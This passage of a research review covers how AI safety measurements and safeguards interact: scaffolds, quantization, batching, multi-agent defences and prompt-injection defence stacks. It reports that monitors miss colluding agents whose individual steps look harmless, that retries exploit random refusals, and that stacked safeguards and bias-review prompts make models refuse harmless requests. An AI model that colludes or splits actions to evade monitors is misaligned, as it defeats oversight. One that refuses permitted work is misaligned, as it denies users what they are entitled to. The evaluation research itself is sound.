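Gringras also divided the variation in all 60,112 outcomes among its sources. The benchmark accounted for 15.1% and the scaffold for 0.5%. The scaffold-benchmark interaction accounted for 1.5%, and the model-scaffold interaction for 0.5%. Another 77.6% was unexplained, largely because questions within the same benchmark differ in difficulty.

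A reader could easily take 0.5% to mean that scaffolds don't matter. A short calculation shows why that would be wrong. An outcome that is safe with probability p has variance p(1 − p). About 74% of all the responses were safe, so the total variance is about 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.19. The rates in the four configurations were 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%, and their average squared distance from their mean is about 0.00086:

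0.00086 / 0.19 = 0.0045, or about 0.45%

This is close to the published share, which comes from a model that also allows for the missing Gemini data. A 7.3-point loss in one of four configurations accounts for only about half a percent of the variance. Even very effective safeguards look minor by this measure. A filter that cut harmful completions from 20% to 2%, tested on equal numbers of requests with and without it, would explain only about 8% of the variance.

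Averaging shrinks the scaffold's share further, because score increases for one model offset decreases for another in the main effect. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score varied by 47.5 points between scaffolds, but one model's result on one benchmark contributes little to a total over all models and benchmarks.

The benchmark's 15.1% share reflects the choice of benchmarks more than the models. With direct calls, the average score was 90.8% on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy. Replacing the sycophancy questions with easier ones would shrink the benchmark's share even if the scaffolds worked exactly as before. The ratio of about 33 between the two shares is therefore specific to this set of tests.

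Gringras then asked whether a model's average over all the benchmarks and scaffolds is a reliable measure of its safety. The generalizability coefficient, G, estimates how much of the variation in such averages reflects stable differences between models, and how much depends on which tests the evaluator happened to use. With four scaffolds and four benchmarks,

G = M / (M + MS/4 + MB/4 + R/16)

M is the variance between models' underlying averages, MS and MB are the variances of the model-by-scaffold and model-by-benchmark interactions, and R is the remaining variance. G is near 1 if the models would keep their positions under other scaffolds and benchmarks, and near 0 if their positions depend on which scaffolds and benchmarks were selected.

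The estimate of G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Only five models had complete data, which is too few to distinguish a useless composite score from a very good one. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58. The first version of the study had reported a G of 0.000, and Gringras claimed in a blog post on that basis that no composite safety index built from these benchmarks was reliable at all. The revised figures don't support so strong a claim, but they do support Gringras's current advice not to base a deployment decision on a single composite score whose reliability nobody has established.

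### A clinical study in which the deployment dominates

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) attributed 43% of the variation in accuracy and 45% of the variation in high-risk errors to the deployment, compared with 9% and 8% to the model's family. They gave 34 models the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions, for 40,800 answers in total. An error counted as high-risk if the model chose a wrong option that a radiologist had said could lead to serious harm if a doctor acted on it.

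| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Same explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Retrieved reference text | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

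Dangerous overconfidence means a clinically risky wrong answer that the model gave consistently when asked the same question several times.

The shares of variation in this study and in Gringras's aren't comparable. Wind and colleagues divided up the variation among 204 averages, one for each model in each condition. Averaging over 200 questions removes most of the variation between individual questions, which made up most of Gringras's total. The deployment's share would therefore be larger in the clinical study even if its effects were the same size in both studies.

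Most of the variation between conditions comes from the two that include a clinician's explanation. Leaving them out reduces the variance between the condition averages by about 95%, for both accuracy and high-risk errors, and average accuracy in the other four ranges only from 73.5% to 78.1%. The clinicians knew the correct answer when they wrote the explanations, so Wind and colleagues treat these two conditions as an upper limit rather than something a hospital could deploy. The study is good evidence that excellent reference material makes answers safer, but much weaker evidence that the deployment choices a hospital could realistically make matter more than the model.

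The realistic conditions do contain an interaction between the model and the multi-step search that is not visible in the averages. Dangerous overconfidence averaged 8.0% both with the question alone and with the search, but the search lowered the rate in 14 of the 34 models and raised it in 18. Accuracy improved on average, so a hospital that checked only accuracy could have adopted the search and ended up with more mistakes that were both confident and harmful.

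### Precision and temperature

A company may store a model at lower precision to cut costs and raise the temperature to make its answers less repetitive. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested whether each change worsens the other's effect on safety. They crossed nine models with three precisions and six temperatures, ran 161 of the 162 combinations, and had a panel of six models judge about 322,000 responses.

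Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit precision left the attack success rate unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which started with the weakest safety and whose attack success rate nearly doubled, from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Changing precision and temperature together usually did less damage than the sum of their separate effects, so an operator who tested each change separately and added up the results would usually overestimate the danger. Prasad and Pal's interaction index, which is positive when the two changes compound each other, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. The lower end isn't close to zero, so the two settings do interact in some models.

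The 8-bit and 4-bit versions used different compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, so any difference in their results could come from the method instead of the number of bits.

Temperature affected the consistency of safety results more than their average. Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1.0, even where average attack success had hardly changed. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports the same pattern for four models and 876 prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate at which verdicts flipped between repeated runs rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Across the four models, the compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, possibly because more random answers are less coherent and so less useful to an attacker.

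Variation between responses to the same prompt matters because attackers can try again. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed on average. If the same 5% of prompts always succeed and the rest always fail, repeating a prompt doesn't help. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who sends one prompt 20 times has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluation that samples each prompt once would report an attack success rate of about 5% in both cases.

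The effect of temperature on average harmfulness also depends on the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased average harmfulness in Llama-based models but had no discernible effect in Mistral-based ones.

### Batching

Alotaibi and Ahmed showed through repeated runs that the way a server groups requests into batches can change a model's wording. But a change in wording does not necessarily turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

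Kadadekar's *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* compared the same prompts under different batch conditions and found that batching affected safety and capability prompts at similar rates. The verdict initially changed on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of capability prompts, but Kadadekar checked the 63 suspected flips and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. That lowered the safety rate to 0.16%, close to the uncorrected capability rate. In an extension to 15 models, the two kinds of prompt flipped at nearly equal rates.

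The remaining flips do come from batching. Kadadekar re-ran 55 suspected cases on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. 22 of the flips recurred under standard settings, and none did with an option that makes the calculations independent of batch size. A separate test found no overall effect from the mix of requests sharing a batch, but it could detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points, almost 30 times the corrected flip rate.

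A 0.16% flip rate is too small to matter for most safeguard tests, but it could matter to someone trying to show that a system's failure rate is even lower.

### Telling models to check for bias

Instructing a model to look for bias in an answer is a safeguard, and Gringras tested it on all six models. Each model answered 300 BBQ questions directly and then through a chain of four calls with minimal, moderate or aggressive instructions to look for bias. A parallel test used 300 TruthfulQA questions and instructions about common misconceptions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the direct answers to those given under the most aggressive instructions.

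| Model | Bias review (BBQ) | Misconception review (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | −2.3 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −4.0 | +4.3 |
| Llama 4 | −4.3 | +18.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −12.3 | +12.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.0 | +3.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −22.0 | +6.3 |

The bias review lowered accuracy in every model, mostly on questions where the passage clearly gave the answer. Across the six models, the share of these questions answered "unknown" rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. This is much like a false refusal, since the model withholds an answer it could safely give. The main experiment's critic, which also looked for bias, similarly lowered accuracy on such questions from 84.9% to 67.9%.

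The extra calls were not the cause on BBQ, because the chain with minimal instructions changed accuracy by no more than 4 points in any model. They may have been part of the cause on TruthfulQA, where Llama gained 10.3 of its 18.7 points from the minimal chain alone.

The size of the damage clearly depends on the model. Mistral lost 19.7 points more than Opus, and the standard error of that difference would be under 4 points if the answers were independent. Gringras presents these results as descriptive and didn't run the tests planned for them, but a gap this large doesn't need a sensitive test to detect. A developer who tried the bias review on Opus would have thought it did almost no damage.

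### Defences in systems of several agents

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, built a framework for testing defences in systems where several AI agents work together. It lets researchers vary the attack, the defence, the task and the way the agents communicate. They ran about 90 conditions, a small part of what the framework allows, and compared four defences:

- a system prompt that warned the agents about attacks;
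- a monitor, a small separate model that scored each action on its own and blocked suspicious ones;
- a guardian, which worked like the monitor but also saw the agent's earlier actions;
- a dual-model design, in which one model without tools summarised all outside content, and the model with tools saw only the summary.

The next table shows attack success rates in a "star" layout, where one agent coordinates the others, with 95% intervals in brackets. In the first two columns, the user asks for something harmful. In the third, an attacker controls one of several coding agents, and in the fourth, two coding agents secretly cooperate.

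| Defence | Harmful web tasks | Malware requests | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% (27–46) | 11% (7–17) | 72% (58–83) | 30% (19–44) |
| System prompt | 7% (3–14) | 0% (0–2) | 64% (50–76) | 40% (28–54) |
| Monitor | 10% (6–17) | 0% (0–2) | 12% (6–24) | 30% (19–44) |
| Guardian | 9% (5–16) | 0% (0–2) | 12% (6–24) | 34% (22–48) |
| Dual-model design | 9% (5–16) | 9% (5–14) | 48% (35–62) | 24% (14–37) |

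The monitor reduced attack success by 60 percentage points against a compromised agent but did not reduce it against colluding agents, so the interaction is 60 points (95% interval 40 to 80). Half of this comes from the different baselines. Only 30% of collusion attempts succeeded without a defence, so even a monitor that stopped all of them would have reduced success by only 30 points, leaving an interaction of 30. The other 30 points arise because the monitor did not reduce the success of collusion attempts.

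Hagag and colleagues explain this failure by noting that each step a colluding agent takes can look harmless by itself. The guardian saw more than single steps, but it kept a separate history for each agent, so it may never have seen the two halves of a plan together. The instructions may also have contributed, because the attack-specific criteria listed for the monitor and the guardian describe injected instructions and compromised agents but not collusion. A monitor might do better if it had a description of collusion or could see both agents at once.

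The system prompt worked well when the user asked for something harmful but, unlike the monitor, had no measurable effect on an agent that an attacker controlled. Comparisons between the web, malware and coding columns need some caution because Hagag and colleagues used the most vulnerable model for each scenario, so a difference could come from the model, the task or the attack. Comparisons between the two coding columns don't have this problem.

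The defences also differed in how much they disrupted ordinary work. The dual-model design reduced the agents' completion rate on ordinary coding tasks by 9.2 percentage points (interval 4.5 to 14.0), because the summaries left out useful information. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but completion rates hardly changed because the agents tried again. For agents, the share of tasks with a wrongly blocked action can therefore greatly overstate the disruption to users. Raising the monitor's threshold removed the wrong blocks but increased the compromised agent's attack success rate from 12% to 30%.

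With no defence in place, attack success on the web tasks rose from 17% when the model Qwen3-235B worked alone to 36% in the star layout, a difference of 19 points (interval 7 to 31). By itself, this rise is only a change in baseline risk, although Hagag and colleagues present it as an example of architecture interacting with the choice of defence.

In some configurations, a defence has nothing to prevent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone without a defence, carried out none of the harmful web tasks. In a simulated project-planning task, colluding agents gained no advantage over honest ones, and no defence made a detectable difference. Every defence would look useless if tested in either setting, but that result would not show how well it works in settings where the attack succeeds.

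All these attacks followed fixed templates. Attackers who adapted to the defences would probably succeed more often, as Hagag and colleagues acknowledge, and the monitor's 60-point benefit might not hold against them.

### When the scoring creates the interaction

A judge that makes mistakes doesn't necessarily spoil a comparison. Let d be the share of unsafe responses that the judge correctly marks as unsafe, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly marks as unsafe. Then

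measured unsafe rate = f + (d − f) × true unsafe rate

If d and f are the same in every cell, the judge's errors shrink every difference between cells to d − f times its true size. This can hide a real interaction in percentage points, but it can't create one. The errors can create a false interaction if their rates depend on the configuration.

Suppose that 10% of responses are unsafe both in a chat window and in an agent. The judge catches all of them, but it also wrongly flags 2% of safe responses in chat and 20% in the agent, where responses are longer and harder to read. The measured unsafe rates are then 11.8% in chat and 28% in the agent. If a filter made the agent's responses as short and clear as those in chat, the agent's measured rate would drop to 11.8%. The filter would seem to work in the agent but not in chat, although it had no effect on safety in either.

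Gringras used a keyword scorer to identify refusals, but it could mistake the long explanations that scaffolds tend to produce for partial compliance. Its verdicts differed considerably from those of a model acting as judge, with agreement of 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek's refusals on borderline questions appeared to weaken by 14.2 points with the keyword scorer but to strengthen by 3.6 points with the judge. The share of intermediate calls that appeared to leak information was 39.3% with the keyword scorer and 4.4% with the judge. Two judge models agreed with each other on about 95% of the responses checked.

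A simpler bug produced an even larger false difference. While comparing commercial agent frameworks, Gringras used a program that looked for a single capital letter as the answer to a multiple-choice question. It sometimes mistook the word "I" for an answer. The bug mainly affected a framework that usually replied in long sentences, which appeared to differ by 48 points from one that usually replied with just a letter. Fixing the bug reduced the gap to 15 points. Reading the raw responses revealed the mistake, which an extensive set of alternative statistical analyses had missed.

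Under map-reduce, 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice responses contained no choice that a program could read, compared with 0.3% for direct calls. Gringras counted these responses as unsafe. Leaving them out shrinks Opus's loss on the three multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7. The 14.7-point figure is more relevant to an operator whose software needs a readable answer, and the 10.7-point figure to someone who wants to know whether the model became more biased or sycophantic.

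The effect of question format is the hardest to interpret. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the sycophancy questions, Opus's score rose from 42.1% to 75.0% in the open-ended format, while GPT-5.2's rose only from 57.1% to 60.0%, reversing their ranking. This could be a real interaction between model and format, or it could come from the scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers and a judge model graded the open-ended ones. The judge wasn't lenient on every benchmark, since scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 9.2 points in the open-ended format. But each benchmark had its own grading instructions, so the judge may have been lenient on some and not others. Having people grade a sample of the open-ended answers, without knowing which model wrote them, would help show whether the scoring caused the reversal.

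Some of Gringras's figures changed considerably between versions. The blog post about the first version gave average BBQ scores of 83.0% for multiple-choice questions and 99.2% for open-ended ones, a gap of 16.2 points. The October 2026 revision has the same open-ended score but a multiple-choice score of 94.3%, which reduces the gap to 4.8 points. The revision did not change the 7.3-point loss under map-reduce or the 35.6-point difference between Opus and Llama.

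## What happens when safeguards are combined?

Combined safeguards often perform differently than their separate tests predict. Training a new safeguard into a model can undo part of an earlier one. Safeguards that run side by side can miss the same attacks, refuse harmless requests that none of them would refuse alone, or stop an agent from doing its job. Some pairs work better together than their separate results suggest.

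### Training one safeguard after another

A company that has trained its model to refuse harmful requests may later have to remove personal data from it or reduce its bias. Each of these changes alters the same weights. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, measured what the second change does to the first. They used six defences:

| Target risk | Defence | What it does to the model |
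|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | DPO | Trains it to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones |
| Harmful answers | CAT | Trains it to stay safe under small disturbances to its representation of the prompt |
| Privacy | NPO | Makes the answers it should forget less likely |
| Privacy | RMU | Scrambles the activations linked to the content it should forget |
| Bias | Unbias | Unlearns stereotyped associations |
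| Bias | Task-vector editing | Subtracts a change in the weights associated with bias |

The experiment covered six open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, all with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each of the six defences can precede four others that target a different risk, which makes 24 ordered pairs per model and 144 in total.

Meng and colleagues measured safety as the share of 404 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully. For privacy, they first trained every model on facts about fictitious authors, then measured how much of that information it could still reproduce. For bias, they measured how far the model's choices between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences were from an even split.

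Let R₀ be the first defence's target risk at the start, R₁ the same risk after the first defence, and R₂ the risk after both. The Relative Regression Rate (RRR) is the share of the first defence's gain that the second one reverses:

RRR = (R₂ − R₁) / (R₀ − R₁)

An RRR of 0 means the second defence left the gain intact, 1 means it erased the gain, and a negative value means it lowered the first risk further. On Llama 3.2 1B, DPO cut harmful answers from 65.4% to 46.7%, and NPO then raised them to 51.0%, so the RRR is (51.0 − 46.7) / (65.4 − 46.7) = 0.23.

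Meng and colleagues define a conflict as a case where the second defence reduces the risk it targets but the risk targeted by the first defence rises. This happened in 57 of the 144 ordered pairs: 30 of the 48 that began with a bias defence, 18 of the 48 that began with a safety defence, and 9 of the 48 that began with a privacy defence. They trained each pair only once, so these counts don't show how often the same pairs would conflict if trained again.

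Of the 57 conflicts, 26 reversed less than a tenth of the first defence's gain, and ten reversed more than half of it. The smallest RRR was 0.0004.

The most consistent pattern is that CAT weakened the earlier bias defence in all 12 cases, reversing between 19% and 72% of the gain, while DPO did so in only 5 of 12. CAT's result held across six models, which is hard to attribute to luck in training, even for a pattern picked out after the results were in. The reason may have more to do with CAT's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, than with safety as such. That rate was 200 times DPO's, and large changes to the weights are more likely to disturb the effects of earlier training.

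The RRR can also rank conflicts misleadingly. On Qwen2.5 7B, CAT cut harmful answers from 68.1% to 0.6%, and task-vector editing then raised them to 28.7%. That is an increase of 28 percentage points, with an RRR of 0.42. On Gemma 2 2B, Unbias raised harmful answers after DPO by only 13 points, but the RRR was 0.80 because DPO had not reduced them much.

### How the pair, the order and the model matter

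NPO's effect on harmful answers from Llama 3.2 1B depended on which safety defence was applied before it. NPO raised the rate of harmful answers from 46.7% to 51.0% after DPO, but lowered it from 29.5% to 25.9% after CAT. CAT had already cut the privacy measure from 0.70 to 0.14, so NPO may have had less left to change.

The order and the model matter too. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that two of the models answered harmfully.

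| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither defence | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| DPO only | 46.7% | 40.5% |
| NPO only | 54.2% | 80.8% |
| DPO, then NPO | 51.0% | 51.9% |
| NPO, then DPO | 25.9% | 60.8% |

Llama is much safer when DPO is applied last, while Gemma is safer with DPO first. Each cell had only one training run, so it is unclear how much of the 25-point gap on Llama a second run would reproduce.

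Under the paper's definition, DPO followed by NPO is a conflict on both models, while NPO followed by DPO is a conflict on neither. Yet Gemma gave more harmful answers after NPO and then DPO than it did before any defence. The RRR doesn't capture this because it measures only whether the second defence weakened the first. NPO had made Gemma less safe, and DPO reversed only part of that effect. A developer choosing an order should therefore compare the finished models on every risk.

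Safeguards can also conflict without interacting. On Gemma, NPO makes the model less safe both alone (by 23.9 points) and after DPO (by 11.4 points). On Llama, NPO alone lowers harmful answers by about 11 points but raises them by 4.3 points after DPO, a crossover. Changing the order would be enough to fix the conflict on Llama, while Gemma probably needs a different way to remove the private data.

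To look for a cause, Meng and colleagues examined the activations in 11 selected cases. For safety, they found a direction in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and measured how far each defence moved the activations along it. They did the same for the other two risks. The second defence pushed the activations back in all eight cases where the first defence's protection weakened, and pushed them further the same way in the other three.

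They then changed the second round of training to penalise pushing back. In six conflicts, the penalty brought the RRR to zero or below, and the second defence kept at least 96.9% of its own gain. This is good evidence that developers can avoid some conflicts, although Meng and colleagues chose the six from cases they had already analysed.

### Side effects on other risks

NPO's effect on Gemma's safety is a side effect of a single defence. In *From Defender to Devil?*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) looked for such side effects in 14 published models, which used 12 defence methods between them. They compared each model with its undefended original on nine measures of safety, fairness and privacy.

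All four models with a fairness defence got worse on all three privacy measures. They also complied with more harmful requests and wrongly refused more harmless ones. With a fairness edit to Llama 2 7B, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by 72% and the rate of wrongly refusing harmless ones rose by 20%.

Some safety defences improved a model's visible behaviour but worsened behaviour that was harder to see. A version of the model Zephyr with RMU refused more direct requests for private information, which lowered that risk score by 37%, so an evaluator who counted only refusals would have recorded an improvement in privacy. But the model also revealed 27% more real email addresses when researchers prompted it to complete them.

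These are all relative changes, not percentage points. The significance tests compared five runs of the same trained model, so they can rule out randomness in the answers as the cause, but they cannot show that training another model with the same defence would have the same side effects.

Researchers knew about side effects of this kind before they studied them in chatbots. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed them across machine learning, mainly in classifiers. For instance, adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool with manipulated inputs, but it also makes the model's behavior on records it was trained on differ more from its behavior on new ones. An attacker can use that difference to work out more easily whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

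Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorisation cause most such effects. For example, a classifier that has to treat groups equally may memorise some records from minority groups, which makes those records easier to identify. Memorisation could help explain why fairness defences raised privacy risks in language models, though the 2025 study by Meng and colleagues instead proposes that the cause is a small set of neurons that increase one risk while reducing another.

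### How often two layers fail together

Classifiers and filters that run alongside a model do not change its weights, so they cannot undo its training. The main worry about combining them is that they may miss the same attacks.

Suppose that a share p₁ of attacks gets past the first layer and a share p₂ gets past the second. Let b₁ be 1 if an attack gets past the first layer and 0 if it doesn't, and define b₂ in the same way for the second. The product b₁b₂ is 1 only when the attack passes both, so its average is the joint attack success rate. The covariance of b₁ and b₂ is that average minus p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which for yes-or-no outcomes are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives:

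joint attack success = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Filters A and B from the earlier example let through 20% and 30% of the attacks that reach them, so the square root is √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.183.

With ρ = 0: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%

With ρ = 0.5: 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183 = 0.152, or 15.2%

Adding B to A therefore stops another 14 attacks in every hundred if the filters fail independently, and about 5 if their failures have a correlation of 0.5, which removes roughly two-thirds of B's benefit. B stops no additional attacks only at ρ = 0.76, the highest correlation these two failure rates allow, where every attack that passes A also passes B. Multiplying the failure rates, which made the filters' effects additive on a log scale, is correct only when ρ = 0.

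Two filters can be correlated even if they work in completely different ways, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose half of all attacks are crude and both filters stop them all. Of the sophisticated half, A lets through 40% and B lets through 60%, independently. Overall, A lets through 20% of attacks and B lets through 30%. Multiplying these rates predicts that 6% of attacks pass both filters, but the actual figure is twice that, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12%. If A instead let through only crude attacks and B only sophisticated ones, no attack would pass both. Engineers met this problem long before language models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes how Littlewood and Miller modelled coincident failures in systems that different teams had developed.

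### Three ways to measure a stack

The formula assumes that both layers face the same attack. Real attackers adapt to whatever they face, and a prompt that gets past one safeguard may look nothing like the prompt that gets past another. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore distinguish three estimands, meaning three different quantities that a study of a stack might set out to estimate:

- **Shared vulnerable behaviours.** The attacker designs a separate prompt against each safeguard, and the study asks whether the same harmful requests get through.
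- **Joint failure on the same input.** Both safeguards receive an identical prompt. This is the quantity in the formula.
- **Failure of the assembled stack.** The attacker works against all the safeguards at once, as someone attacking a real product would.

None of these can replace another. For example, two safeguards might each fail on every harmful request, but only with prompts that the other would have caught. Their shared vulnerability would then be total, even though no single prompt in the test got past both.

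Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated all three for their seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B. For shared vulnerable behaviours, the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. As a control, two independent runs of the same attack against the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, so the pairs' correlations are little evidence that the safeguards have common weaknesses. The pairs mostly agreed because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, with or without safeguards.

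In a test of whether safeguards fail on the same inputs, a text filter and a probe had a correlation of exactly 1 over 800 attack prompts, because neither blocked any of them and both passed on the model's own answer each time. Running the unprotected model on the same prompts reveals this, and Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend doing so in every such test.

The attack success rate measured with all the safeguards running together was compared with a rate predicted from tests of each safeguard alone. For the prediction, a harmful request counted as successful only if it had got past every safeguard in those separate tests.

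| Stack | Strongest safeguard alone | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |

The prediction was 10 points too low for the six safeguards, and 7 to 9 points too low for each of four pairs that they also tested. Alotaibi and Ahmed blame interactions between the safeguards. Randomness in the attack would produce much the same gap, however. Each run against the unprotected model succeeded on about 74% of requests, and the correlation between runs was 0.62, so by the formula the share that succeeded in both runs was

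0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.667

Requiring success in two runs thus lowers the rate from 74% to 67% even with no safeguard present. That 7-point drop matches the gap for the pairs, and requiring success in six runs would lower the rate further. The prediction is still a poor guide to how the stack will perform, but its error is not good evidence that the safeguards weaken each other.

### False refusals that no safeguard causes alone

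When each safeguard was tested alone, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one, so the predicted false refusal rate was 60%. The combined safeguards refused 83, consisting of those 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The gap was the same in all three repetitions. Attack randomness cannot explain it, because nobody optimises harmless prompts.

The system prompt and the vote over altered copies probably cause the extra refusals, since both change how the model generates its answer. When they run together, the model reads a scrambled request along with an instruction to be cautious, and it may refuse a request that it would have answered under either change alone. On a second sample of harmless prompts, from OR-Bench, the predicted refusal rate was 90%, but the stack refused 398 of 400 prompts (99.5%).

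On Vicuna-7B, the full stack lowered attack success by less than a percentage point compared with the guard model alone, and raised false refusals by 57 points. The test on the study's other model, Llama 2 7B, revealed little because it refused half of the harmless prompts without any safeguards and all of them with the full stack.

### A stack that no attack defeated

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in emails or web pages that an agent may read. In *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 defences against it, alone and in combination, on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirteen defences allow 19,045 ordered stacks of one to four, so they had to choose which to test. They picked five stacks of four and tested those and every smaller stack contained in them, keeping the order fixed. Including the undefended agent, this made 66 configurations.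 They ran each configuration on 40 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack, and 240 times under attack.

One of the four-defence stacks contained:

- Spotlighting, which adds marker characters to outside text so that the model can recognise it;
- PromptArmor, which neutralises suspicious text in the results that tools return;
- TaskShield, which checks each proposed tool call against the user's request;
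- CommandSans, which deletes text that looks like a command from tool results.

No attack succeeded against this stack. But the agent completed only 2 of the 40 ordinary tasks, or 5%, compared with 80% for the undefended agent.

Since Chen and colleagues tested every subset of the four defences, their results form a full factorial with 16 cells. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed.

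| Other defences active | Without CommandSans | With CommandSans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 72.5% |
| Spotlighting | 67.5% | 20% |
| PromptArmor | 72.5% | 70% |
| TaskShield | 57.5% | 50% |
| Spotlighting and PromptArmor | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| Spotlighting and TaskShield | 72.5% | 10% |
| PromptArmor and TaskShield | 62.5% | 22.5% |
| All three | 57.5% | 5% |

CommandSans alone lowers task success by 7.5 percentage points, so its effect would look fairly small if each defence were tested only on its own. When Spotlighting and TaskShield are also in place, adding CommandSans lowers task success by 62.5 points. Averaged over the settings of the other two defences, the drop from CommandSans is 15.6 points without TaskShield and 40.6 with it, an interaction of 25 points. This interaction has a standard error of about 7 points if the runs are treated as independent, so it is unlikely to be due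 to chance. Results for single configurations are much less certain, because each was tested on only 40 tasks and has a standard error of up to 8 points.

### Why low attack success can mean a broken system

A hijacked agent does harm by using its tools, so defences that leave it unable to make a valid tool call stop both the attack and the user's task. In the 240 attacked runs of the four-defence stack, the agent never used a tool that could change anything, such as sending a message or editing a file. It completed the user's task in only 7% of those runs.

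An incompetent agent can have an attack success rate of zero without any defences. When Chen and colleagues ran the small model Llama 3.1 8B undefended, no attack succeeded, but it completed only 5% of ordinary tasks. Judged by attack success alone, it would tie with the four-defence stack.

The stack's perfect score was also barely better than that of far more useful configurations. Spotlighting and TaskShield by themselves let through 1 attack in 240, which could easily differ from the stack's 0 by chance. They completed 72.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with the stack's 5%, and that gap is too large to be chance.

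The four-defence stack had blocked every attack until Chen and colleagues wrote attacks specifically for each complete stack. Of the attacks written for the four-defence stack, 8% succeeded against it and 14% succeeded against the undefended agent. Attacks written for a pair of defences, TaskShield and CommandSans, succeeded 11% of the time against the pair and 44% of the time without defences. The pair had the higher attack success rate but also the larger effect, a reduction of 33 percentage points compared with 6.

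### How defences break each other

Three of the researchers compared each of the four-defence stack's 38 failed tasks with the same task under smaller stacks. They traced 30 failures to combinations of defences and 6 to a single defence that failed in the same way by itself. The cause of the other 2 was unclear. The 30 failures from combinations fell into three groups.

In the first, one defence removes information that another part of the system needs. A user asked the agent to post an exact message in the Slack channel with the most members. A paraphrasing defence reworded the request, and the agent posted the reworded message. In another run of this task, the agent looked up the membership of every channel and chose correctly, but TaskShield never received the membership lists, so it couldn't confirm the choice and blocked the message.

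In the second group, the defences run in the wrong order. CommandSans ignores any text shorter than eight characters. Spotlighting's markers are eight characters long, so text that passes through Spotlighting first is never short enough to ignore. In one task, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" into a file. Spotlighting lengthened the title, CommandSans deleted "Help" as a command, and the agent wrote only "me". When CommandSans ran first, the agent copied the title correctly in all four attempts.

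In the third, a defence changes things it should leave alone. Spotlighting added its markers to the file number "3", so the agent asked for a file that didn't exist. Exempting file numbers from marking fixed the problem.

Such faults can be ordinary programming errors. *The Price of Safety* (2026) studied defences against false memories planted in an agent. When it combined four of these defences, one component lost access to the memory store and failed on every question. The researchers noticed the fault because the component crashed, and they fixed it before the runs they reported. If the component had returned empty results instead, the failure could have been mistaken for a valid measurement.

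Repairs can recover some of the lost function. Chen and colleagues changed the four-defence stack so that cleaned text kept a record of its source. Completion of ordinary tasks rose from 5% to 35%, and still no attack succeeded, but completion remained far below the undefended agent's 80%.

They also turned their manual repairs into a set of rules and gave them to an AI coding agent, which used them to repair six other stacks of two defences. Completion of ordinary tasks rose from 66.7% to 100%, compared with 85.4% when the agent had only the defences' source code. Each stack was tested on just eight of these tasks. No attack had succeeded before the repairs, so the experiment could not show whether they weakened any protection.

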